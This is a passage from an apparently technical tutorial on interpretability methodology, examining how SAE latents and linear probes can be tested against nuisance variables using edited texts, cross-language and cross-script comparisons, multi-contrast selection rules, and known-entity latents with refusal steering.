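The latent depends mainly on the grammatical words. Nonsense words can't explain the result, because the first two edits both add them and only the second has a large effect. The label "Romance language" still describes the latent well on ordinary text, but it probably won't activate on many French headlines and shopping lists, which leave out words like "la".

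Unlike two natural sentences from different categories, an edited sentence shares almost everything with its original. Let a feature $s$ depend on the target $T$, a nuisance $N$ and everything else in the text, $R$. With $n$ edited pairs, the researcher can estimate

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(T_i, N_i', R_i) - s(T_i, N_i, R_i)\big]$$

where $N_i'$ is the nuisance after the edit. This isolates the nuisance only if the edit leaves $T$ and $R$ alone, which is the hard part in practice.

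Comparing each sentence with its own edited version also reduces noise. Replacing the nouns and verbs with invented ones lowered the firing rate by 4 points, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two separate samples of 1,000 sentences, one edited and one not, would have given a standard error of 1.8 points.

The same approach works on images. A car at a red light has usually slowed down already, so a latent that is active at red lights might track the light or the speed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a driving model that receives a camera image along with the car's recent motion and intended route. Changing green lights to red in the image, with the other inputs held fixed, sharply changed a few latents and switched the model's planned path from driving on to stopping. Those latents can't have been tracking only the car's motion. The edit is one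 of two illustrative cases, so it doesn't show how many latents behave this way.

### The same meaning in another form

Public catalogues label many SAE latents with automatically generated descriptions. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests whether latents with labels such as "diseases and conditions" still fire when the same content appears in another language, alphabet or wording. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss, changing the alphabet while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same.

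Karne used 300 professionally translated sentences in four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. Each version had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts. A language model wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases, 90.7% of the Russian ones and 70.7% of the Serbian ones, and corrected the rest, usually by changing a few words.

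Karne recorded which latents were active in Gemma 3 27B at the last token of each text, using SAEs with 16,384 latents per layer. The Jaccard similarity between the latents active on the two Serbian versions of a sentence averaged 0.73. It was 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 for Serbian and Russian in Cyrillic. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which share little except their meaning, had a similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. Many latents therefore follow meaning across languages, although this doesn't show that any particular label is right.

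To test the labels, Karne matched each sentence with the latents that fired on both its English original and its Russian paraphrase. A language model then removed the latents whose labels described form, such as punctuation or a particular alphabet. Let $\mathcal{P}_\ell$ be the remaining pairs of a latent $i$ and a sentence $s$ in layer $\ell$, and let $F_\ell(s_c)$ be the set of latents active on version $c$ of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of pairs in which the latent fails to fire on that version:

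$$\mathrm{MR}_\ell(c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_\ell|}\sum_{(i,s)\in\mathcal{P}_\ell}\mathbb{1}\big[i \notin F_\ell(s_c)\big]$$

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Serbian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.0% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.1% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% |

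At layer 53 the latents missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the English paraphrases, the largest ratio of the four layers. At layer 16 the ratio was only 1.4. The latents at layer 53 also missed the Serbian versions about twice as often as the Russian ones. The miss rate on unrelated sentences was between 77% and 96%, so the latents were at least fairly selective.

Karne found the same order in two smaller Gemma models. In a late layer of the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, the latents missed 5.9% of the English paraphrases and 53.8% of the Serbian versions. Such a small model may understand Serbian poorly. If its activations don't represent the meaning of a sentence, a latent can't respond to that meaning, so the miss reflects the model's limits more than the latent's.

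### Why the gap is an upper bound

Part of the gap comes from how Karne chose the latents. Every latent tested had already fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase of the sentence, and the two comparison texts in those languages reword those two versions. The latents did not have to pass any test in Serbian.

Suppose, for example, that each latent has an 80% chance of responding to a given concept in English, Russian and Serbian, independently across languages, and responds to a paraphrase whenever it responds to the original. Before any selection, the miss rate is 20% in all three languages. Keeping only the latents that respond in both English and Russian lowers the miss rate to 0% in those languages but leaves it at 20% in Serbian. Selecting on English and Serbian instead would leave Russian at 20%.

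Karne therefore says that the absolute size of the gap is an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian versions is sounder, because neither was used in the selection. Selecting on one of them would have favoured its alphabet. The ratio of Cyrillic misses to Latin misses rises from 1.02 at layer 16 to 1.35 at layer 53 (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). One possible reason is that the training data contained less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin. This would fit the web usage estimates Karne cites, but the experiment doesn't test it.

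Even switching between alphabets changes the token count. Gemma's tokenizer splits Serbian into about 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin letters. This difference accounted for only 3% of the variation in how many active latents the two versions shared, but Karne did not repeat the check for the miss rates. Karne also measured latents only at the last token, so a latent that fired in the middle of the Serbian sentence and then switched off counts as a miss.

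Some misses also occur on sentences that don't contain the concept in the latent's label. Karne examined 60 of the misses by hand. The label fitted the latent's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. One latent labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands in English, Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. In cases like this, the latent responds to something that the label leaves out. Multiplying the miss rates by 0.58 wouldn't correct them, because the concept is probably also absent from some of the sentences on which the latent fired.

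### New texts without a label

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* avoids depending on labels by having a language model write new texts from examples. The model sees 15 short passages that activate a latent, but no description of the latent, and writes about ten new passages with the properties those 15 have in common. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of new passages that activate it. This method controls the input less tightly than editing does, because anything the 15 passages don't have in common can vary.

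The main test used an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. From a sample of 10,000 latents, the researchers kept those with at least 15 activating passages in two million tokens of text, provided that at least 90% of these passages still activated the latent when cut to about 20 tokens. This left 2,061 latents, of which 1,347 had descriptions that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test. Of these well-explained latents, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of the 82 activated on at most a fifth.

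These are 6% and 2% of the well-explained latents, so most passed. But the filter removed about four-fifths of the original sample and favoured common latents that need little context, so the failure rate among the latents it removed could be higher. Ten passages per latent give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the 23 that did are the more convincing failures.

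Some generated passages may have failed to activate a latent because the language model wrote them badly. To check this, annotators compared new passages with the latent's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of real passages that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as unrelated.

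Another problem is that about 30% of the generated passages had five or fewer tokens before the key word, and failures were more common in these passages. The short lead-in may explain three of the eight well-explained latents that had a sensitivity of zero. Giving every passage the same amount of text before the key word would remove its position as a possible cause.

Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. So a researcher who switches to a larger SAE to find a latent specific to French may find one that misses more French text.

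These tests detect misses, but a latent can also fire on texts that lack the property. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests for both errors in step-by-step reasoning. It first removes the surface cues while keeping the reasoning, then removes the reasoning while keeping the cues. It reports that an SAE trained on longer passages rather than single tokens produced features that did well on both tests. Ma and colleagues found no latent in their search that qualified as a reasoning latent, so the unit of text used to train an SAE may matter.

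### The same target with a different nuisance

Klein reversed the first design by holding the target fixed and editing a named nuisance. The study used two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and four combinations of target and nuisance. In the restaurant reviews, the target was service and the nuisance was food. In short biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. The other two combinations used Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target and either negation ("not", "never") or the first person ("I", "my") as the nuisance.

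For each combination and model, Klein trained 70 standard linear probes that differed in layer, method and settings. The target and the nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training texts, depending on the mix. At 50% the nuisance carries no information about the target.

Two of Klein's measures need only labelled texts. Leak asks how well the score $s$ predicts the nuisance among texts with the same target value:

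$$\mathrm{Leak} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t\in\{0,1\}}\left|\mathrm{AUROC}(s \to N \mid T=t) - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

Conflict is the AUROC for the target, computed only on texts where the target and nuisance labels differ, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food.

The third measure, $\mathrm{CF}_N$, uses edits. If $x_i$ is a text and $x_i'$ is a copy in which only the nuisance differs, then

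$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i\,[s(x_i') - s(x_i)]}{\Delta_T}$$

Here $\Delta_T$ is the difference between the mean scores of the two target classes, measured on texts where target and nuisance are independent. The sign $d_i$ is $+1$ if the edit moves the nuisance towards the value that accompanied the target in training, and $-1$ if the edit moves the nuisance away from that value. A $\mathrm{CF}_N$ of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would.

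Four artificial scores show why it helps to have all three measures.

| Score | Leak | Conflict | $\mathrm{CF}_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $T + 0.5N$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $T + 2N$ | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| $-N$ | 0.5 | 1 | undefined |

Without noise, Leak shows whether a score depends on the nuisance but not how strongly. Conflict detects a nuisance weight only if it is large enough to change the ranking, and it gives a perfect result for $-N$, which contains no information about the target beyond its link with the nuisance. Klein therefore treats Conflict as a stress test. $\mathrm{CF}_N$ recovers this weight, but someone has to write the edits.

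Any edit disturbs the activations a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and are meant to leave the target and the nuisance unchanged. The median absolute shift in the score from these edits was between 0.01 and 0.06. If a nuisance edit moves the score by a similar amount, that is weak evidence that the score depends on the nuisance.

### Equally accurate probes

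Klein called two probes equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their AUROCs lay within 0.01 of zero. The table gives the range of $\mathrm{CF}_N$ among the probes equivalent to the most accurate one, all trained on texts where target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time.

| Target | Nuisance | $\mathrm{CF}_N$, Qwen | $\mathrm{CF}_N$, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
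| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative sentiment | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative sentiment | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

At the top of the first range, rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score 83% of the way from one class to the other. For the biographies, 65 of Qwen's 70 probes performed equivalently to the best probe (AUROC 0.998), yet the sensitivity of those 65 to gender varied more than fourfold. The restaurant result is less secure as a comparison of equally good probes, because only nine Qwen probes and eight Gemma probes passed the equivalence test.

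Among accurate probes, higher accuracy did not consistently mean that the nuisance had less effect. Klein compared all standard probes with an AUROC within 0.05 of the best and found that the rank correlation between accuracy and $\mathrm{CF}_N$ ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting. Testing for a response to the target didn't identify the less affected probes either. Every highly accurate restaurant probe responded strongly when an edit changed the opinion of the service, by between 0.84 and 1.19 of the class difference, regardless of how it responded to food.

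In the Amazon reviews, the dependence comes from a correlation that the probes learned from the training sample and that doesn't hold in reviews generally. Negation ordinarily appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. But when Klein made both nuisances agree with the target in 90% of training examples, the median $\mathrm{CF}_N$ was 0.12–0.17 for the first person and only 0.05–0.06 for negation.

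With 50% agreement in training, the most accurate probes had a $\mathrm{CF}_N$ within 0.08 of zero for gender, negation and the first person. Training on a balanced sample therefore removed most of the systematic effect. It worked less well on the restaurant reviews in Qwen, where $\mathrm{CF}_N$ still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Scores for single reviews also changed more than these averages suggest. The median $\mathrm{CF}_N$ was 0.07, but the median of the average absolute change was 0.25, because some food edits raised the service score and others lowered it.

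Balanced data can't remove all of the dependence if the model represents the two properties in similar directions. Suppose an activation is $Tu + Nv$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. If the target and the nuisance are independent, the difference between the class means is exactly $u$. Projecting an activation on it gives

$$u^\top(Tu + Nv) = T + cN$$

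so $\mathrm{CF}_N = c$ even though the training data contain no correlation. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the service and food directions was between 0.65 and 0.83. This overlap approximately predicted the food sensitivity of the probes that use the difference of means. Logistic regression can turn its direction away from the nuisance and inherited much less of the overlap.

### Choosing a probe with the nuisance in mind

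Researchers normally keep the probe with the highest AUROC on development data. Klein compared this with keeping the probe with the highest Conflict. Selecting by Conflict requires nuisance labels on the development data but no edited texts. In another version, Klein added 35 probes trained after erasure. To train these, Klein found the directions in which the mean activation changes with the nuisance within each target class, removed them from the activations, and fitted a logistic regression.

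The table gives the $\mathrm{CF}_N$ of the chosen probe on test data, for Qwen and then Gemma, after training with 90% agreement.

| Nuisance | Highest AUROC | Highest Conflict | Highest Conflict, erasure included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
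| First person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012 for the standard probes and 0.007 when erasure was available. This loss is small given that most of the gender effect was removed, but the service score still moved by a third of the class difference when only the food changed, so it does not measure service alone. Choosing the accurate probe with the lowest Leak was less reliable and slightly increased sensitivity to negation. These gains apply only to the nuisance that the researcher labelled, so a service probe that responds less to food may still respond to how expensive the restaurant was.

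### Objects on random backgrounds

Most horses in photographs stand on grass, so a probe trained to detect horses may respond to the grass instead. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 images with the object and 50 without for each probe. They replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random pictures that did not contain the object. A probe that responds to grass should fail on a horse in front of something else.

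With new backgrounds, the accuracy of the standard probe fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, where guessing gives 50%. A probe that used the difference of means fell from 80.4% to 53.5%. Probes that also learned from outlines of the object did better on the new backgrounds, but even the best of these fell from 72.8% on the unaltered images to 60.7%.

In a second experiment, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that a probe had wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a new probe to separate them from ordinary images without it. Although none of its training images contained the object, the new probe detected it in test images with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probe. Cues from the object's usual surroundings were therefore enough to reach almost the same accuracy.

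The drop on random backgrounds probably overstates the dependence on background. Pasting a horse into a kitchen creates unnatural edges and lighting, which can change the activations for reasons unrelated to grass. A suitable control would be to paste the horse onto a different field. If accuracy stayed near 83% on the new field but fell to 55% in the kitchen, the drop would be due to the change of scenery rather than the pasting.

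Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also computed a robustness score. For a probe direction $v$ of length 1 and a change $\Delta z_i$ in the activations of image $i$, the score is

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z_i|}{\lVert\Delta z_i\rVert}$$

where $N$ is the number of images. For the replaced backgrounds, the standard probe scored 0.938 out of 1, which looks excellent next to an accuracy of 55%. But the activations contain about 100,000 numbers, and in so large a space two random directions are almost perpendicular. A random $v$ would score about 0.997. The probe's average alignment with the change in background, 0.062, is about 25 times what a random direction would have, so the robustness score is easy to misread without that baseline.

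### Checking the edits

Editing a text can change more than the researcher intended, and this is hard to avoid. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also strengthens the criticism. Klein saw signs of this in the probes trained on balanced data. Removing negations shifted their scores slightly, but in the opposite direction from what dependence on negation would predict. A change in the strength of the opinion explains that shift better.

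Exact edits avoid part of the problem. In its mathematics data, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) replaces or removes the sentence that states an opinion. For other text, a language model makes the edit and must leave everything else unchanged, including awkward phrasing. It may also declare an edit infeasible. A second model judges each edit. If an edit fails, a stronger model corrects it once, and the researchers discard it if it fails again.

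Klein showed each pair to two judge models in random order, without indicating which text had been edited. Klein accepted a pair only if both models judged that the target was unchanged, the nuisance had changed, the writing was no less fluent and there was no other major difference in meaning. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used a word list to check the nuisance and also required the models to judge that the strength of the opinion was unchanged.

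To test the two judges, Klein planted errors in edits that both had already accepted. Together, they accepted at most 10% of the edits with a reversed opinion, a changed occupation or garbled wording, and up to 18% of those with a stronger or weaker opinion. Using two judges mattered because one alone accepted 58% to 68% of the changes in strength. Two other language models still found some error in 12% and 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits. They found the most errors where the edit had added a negation, as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary".

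The judges' verdicts on the four main sets of edits differed widely.

| Nuisance | Edits judged | Accepted by both judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the food | 210 | 41% |
| Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Negation | 1,427 | 58% |
| First person | 1,083 | 68% |

A low acceptance rate may mean that the edits are bad or that the judges are strict. Crowd workers, not a language model, wrote the restaurant edits, and other workers labelled the opinions in each version. By these labels, about 83% of the edits in a sample of 529 pairs were correct. The judges rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the correct ones, which implies that they accepted only about 44% of the sample. This filtering raised the share of correct edits to 94%.

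Rejecting edits also changes which texts the result describes. Suppose a latent's firing changes in 5% of the accepted pairs. If every original text had a clean edit, the share over all of them would be between 5% and 12% if the judges had accepted 93% of the edits, but between 2% and 61% if they had accepted 41%. A researcher should therefore report the acceptance rate and compare the results with and without the rejected edits. In Klein's study, the probes ranked similarly either way. For the restaurant reviews in Qwen, however, $\mathrm{CF}_N$ among the most accurate probes ranged from 0.61 to 1.15 on all the edits and from 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted ones, probably because some of the rejected edits had also changed the opinion of the service.

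Some properties can't be edited without changing others. In another test, on online comments, the target was toxicity and the nuisance was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. Klein replaced the name of one group with another, and the judges accepted only 13% of these swaps in one direction and 29% in the other. In a comment such as "the baker discriminated against the gay couple", changing "gay" to "straight" changes what the baker is accused of. One judge rated about half of the swaps in the first direction as also changing how toxic the comment was.

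## Selecting on several contrasts instead of one

The researcher ended up with a latent for Romance languages partly because the selection contrast compared French only with English. On that contrast, a latent that fires on 92% of French and 84% of Italian beats one that fires on 85% of French and no Italian. Adding Italian to the selection would reverse their ranking. But each latent would then have several separation scores, and the researcher would need a rule for combining them.

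### Minimum, average or pool

Suppose the researcher goes back to the full list of latents and compares French with English, German and Italian. Latent A is the one tested so far. Latent B fires on 88% of French sentences, 10% of English, 4% of German and 38% of Italian. Latent C fires on 60% of French sentences, 1% of English, 1% of German and 3% of Italian. The pooled column combines all the negatives, which are 8,000 English sentences, 1,000 German and 1,000 Italian.

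| Latent | French against English | Against German | Against Italian | Minimum | Average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | **0.82** |
| B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.71** | 0.76 |
| C | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | **0.57** | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Each rule picks a different latent. Pooling favours A because most of the negatives are English. The average gives Italian a third of the weight, enough to put B ahead even though B fires on more than a third of Italian sentences. The minimum picks C, which rarely fires on anything but French and misses 40% of French sentences. Someone who wants to find most of the French in a mixed collection might still prefer B.

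Pooling can also fail in a way that the other two rules avoid. Suppose a researcher wants a latent for names known to a model, and collects 900 known and 100 unknown basketball players, and 100 known and 900 unknown songs. A latent that fires on every player and no song fires on 90% of the known names and 10% of the unknown ones, so its pooled score is 0.80, but its score is zero within players and within songs.

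The minimum, however, is sensitive to noise. If a latent's true score is 0.60 on each of four contrasts and every measurement has a standard error of 0.05, its lowest measured score will average about 0.55. A latent with true scores of 0.56, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 will have a measured minimum of about 0.56 and will narrowly win, although its true minimum is lower. The ranking also depends only on each latent's worst contrast, so bad labels in one category can decide the result.

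Selecting on several contrasts makes it harder for a useless latent to be chosen by chance, because it has to score well on all of them. With 50 sentences per language, the best of 131,072 useless latents scored about 0.44 on one contrast. If each latent were scored by its minimum over four separate contrasts of that size, the best would score only about 0.17.

A latent selected by any of these rules still needs a later test. Latent C was chosen partly using Italian, so a fair test needs languages that were not used to choose it. For example, C might fire on half of all Catalan sentences, and the scores in the table would not show it.

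### Players, films, cities and songs

Ferrando and colleagues used the minimum rule to search for latents that separate known from unknown entities. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They prompted Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete statements about each entity, such as where a player was born or who directed a film, and used the answers to sort the entities into known and unknown. They used half of the entities for selection, a tenth for validation and the rest for testing.

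For each entity they recorded the SAE latents at the last token of its name. They computed the separation score of every latent $j$ for each entity type $t$, written $s_j^t$, and chose

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \, \min_t \, s_j^t$$

once for known entities and once, with the sign of the score reversed, for unknown ones. The search covered every layer, and the latents with the highest minimum scores came from the middle layers. A latent for famous films would do badly under this rule because its score on cities would be close to zero.

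Before ranking, Ferrando and colleagues excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, so that the top-ranked latent would be specific to names. Without such a filter, a latent that also fires on ordinary words could rank first, because the selection data contain only the last tokens of names. The filter is coarse. On a different collection of web text, most of the chosen latents fired on 0.2% to 0.9% of tokens, but the unknown-entity latent for Llama 3.1 8B fired on 2.6%, above the cut-off.

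The examples for Gemma 2 2B look convincing. The known-entity latent fires on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Each pair differs by a letter or a word, so the topic of the sentence can't explain which latent fires.

### Steering refusals

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether these latents affect what the model does. Steering means adding a multiple of a latent's direction $d_j$ to the activation $x$ while the model runs,

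$$x_{\mathrm{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

and the SAEs came from the base model, before its training as a chat assistant. The steering took place in the chat model, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. On 100 questions about unknown entities of each type, adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Removing that direction from everything the model's layers write made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a player who does not exist.

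These effects were larger than those of ten random latents at the same strength, but they were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals. The pushes were also large, about twice the length of the activation. For one player unknown to Gemma 2 2B, strengths of 200 to 400 produced refusals, 500 produced a confident claim that he was a footballer, and 1,200 produced broken text. Ferrando and colleagues chose strengths between 400 and 550 using validation data.

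The latent with the best minimum score did not always have the strongest steering effect. Models move information between tokens through attention, and the parts that retrieve facts attend more to known names than to unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the top unknown-entity latent reduced attention to the name significantly more than steering with random latents did in nine of ten comparisons. In Gemma 2 9B, the top latent did so in only one of ten, while the second-ranked latent did so in nine.

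Steering shows that a direction can change refusals, but not what the latent tracks, since a model could decline to answer either because it lacks the facts or because the name is unfamiliar.

### What counts as known

Ferrando and colleagues labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded entities with exactly one correct answer. They acknowledge that a model can guess an attribute, or can know an entity well but fail on the facts they asked about, and say they wanted a reasonable rather than perfect separation.

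The rule is stricter for some types than for others. Players had three attributes (birthplace, birth date and teams), cities and songs had four, and films had six. If a model guessed each attribute with a one-in-five chance of being right, the rule would class 10% of players and 34% of films as known. Cities may be even easier, because the form of a name often reveals the country.

Famous entities that the model recalls poorly are a bigger difficulty. If the model recognises a singer's best-known song but gets the artist, album, year and genre wrong, the song is put in the unknown group with songs the model has never seen. If it gets one attribute right, the song is excluded from the data. The table shows how two kinds of latent would behave.

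| Entity | Label | A latent for familiar names | A latent for recallable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, facts recalled | Known | fires | fires |
| Famous, facts missed | Unknown or discarded | fires | silent |
| Obscure, facts recalled | Known | silent | fires |
| Obscure, facts missed | Unknown | silent | silent |

Only the two middle rows separate the explanations, and both groups are likely to be small. Suppose that in every entity type, 5% of the known entities are obscure and 15% of the unknown ones are famous. A latent that responded only to familiarity would fire on 95% of the known entities and 15% of the unknown ones. It would score 0.80 for players, films, cities and songs, so its minimum would also be 0.80. The minimum rule eliminates latents that depend on the type of entity, but it cannot eliminate a latent that responds to a nuisance variable correlated with the label in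 all four types.

The researcher looking for a French latent would have the same problem after comparing French with English in encyclopedias, novels and forum posts. The selected latent would distinguish the two languages in all three kinds of text, but it could still be one that responds to Romance languages in general.

### Familiarity without recall

Familiarity and recall generally go together. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text and the probability that OLMo, an open language model, recalls it correctly. This correlation makes the two hard to tell apart in an ordinary sample of entities.

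But a famous name can appear constantly in the text without a particular fact about it, and the fact's frequency is what matters there. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that the gap between knowing an entity's name and knowing when it was founded widens as the entity becomes more prominent. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of the questions about founding years and to under 1% of those about capitals, since almost any four-digit number looks like a plausible year. Ferrando and colleagues included dates among the attributes they used for players, films and songs, so some of their famous entities may have missed the "known" label because of the facts in the test.

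Researchers can also measure familiarity and recall separately. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) does this by testing a Qwen model on 19 companies. For each company, six questions tested identity (matching names with stock-market symbols and recognising the industry), and four tested recall of two past revenue figures. The average score was 0.72 for identity and 0.42 for revenue. A revenue figure is harder to learn than a stock symbol, so the two averages don't show that familiarity and recall are separate properties inside the model. However, revenue scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a single "known company" label would cover very different levels of recall.

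*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside a model when it gets a fact wrong about a subject it has many associations with. The paper's example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago, and the same link gives a correct answer when the question is where he studied or worked.

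To find such errors, they asked Llama 3 8B 12,293 questions, then repeated the run with attention from the subject's name blocked and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated with the subject if the change exceeded the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

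Existing methods that detect errors from the model's internal signals distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, and associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69. The activation vectors at the subject's name were also about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, and shorter for unassociated errors. Part of this similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from the definition, because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how much the model relied on the subject. But they got the same pattern when they disturbed the activations at the name instead of blocking attention, and the definition does not guarantee that result.

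Popularity explains much of the split. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most viewed, the shares were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up 29% of that group's errors. If the known-entity latent behaves like these signals, it will fire on famous names whether or not the answer is right. Cheang and colleagues studied whole activation vectors, not single SAE latents, so this still needs to be checked. A suitable test would compare how often the latent fires on subjects whose attributes the model recalls and on equally popular subjects whose attributes it gets wrong.

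### Checks made after the selection

Ferrando and colleagues ran several checks that were not part of their selection. In one, they displayed the latents' activations on sentences that a language model had written about things not used in the selection. Twenty sentences were about real companies, landmarks and theories, such as Walmart, the Acropolis and the theory of evolution. Another twenty were about invented things with names like "Quixium" and "Khalindor". Based on this check, they describe the latents as highly general.

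This tests the latent on new entity types, which the selection could not do. But the examples are shown without firing rates, and the fantasy names are easy negatives because they look invented, so a latent that detects strange spellings would also pass. The fantasy list also includes the Philosopher's Stone and the Jabberwock, which certainly appear in the models' training data. Plausible names for companies that don't exist would be a harder test.

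Another check used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of new songs that activate | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| the unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The unknown-entity latent fires more often in all three models, as expected, but it misses 47% of the new songs in Gemma 2 2B, and the known-entity latent fires on more than a fifth of them in Gemma 2 9B. Some of these failures may be reasonable, because new songs often reuse old titles and common phrases. Songs were one of the four types used in the selection, so this check tests the latents on new songs, not on a new kind of entity. The check also can't separate familiarity from recall, because the models had neither seen the songs nor learned facts about them.

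Ferrando and colleagues also considered the rival explanation that a known-entity latent might simply fire on predictable tokens. For example, "Jordan" is easy to predict after "Michael", unlike the last token of an obscure name. They compared each latent's activation with the token's probability across a large sample of web text and found correlations between −0.000 and 0.067, which they call negligible.

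For a latent that rarely fires, a correlation of 0.067 is not so small. If a latent is either on or off and fires on a share $p$ of tokens, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in average token probability between the tokens that activate the latent and the rest, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of token probability over all tokens. With $p = 0.006$, the square root is 0.077, so even a difference of a full standard deviation gives only $r = 0.077$. The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B, with $r = 0.067$, would therefore fire on tokens that are about 0.87 standard deviations more predictable than average. The same calculation gives 0.66 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.07 in Llama 3.1 8B. Predictability is therefore an unlikely explanation in Llama and remains a possible one in Gemma. Comparing known and unknown names with equally predictable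 last tokens would test it directly.

Ferrando and colleagues also used this logic to search for signs of uncertainty in a chat version of Gemma. They compared the activations just before right and wrong answers, leaving out questions the model declined. They ranked each latent by its lowest t-statistic (the difference in means divided by its standard error) across films, cities and songs. They excluded players because the model declined almost every question about them. The top latent predicted errors on test questions with an AUROC of 0.73.

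In ordinary web text, that latent fired on sentences saying that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, or that the police had not disclosed a man's condition. Those sentences describe missing information in the world, which need not involve any uncertainty in the model. Selecting the latent on three entity types had not suggested that it might respond to such descriptions, but examining unrelated text did.

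### One contrast in 36 wordings

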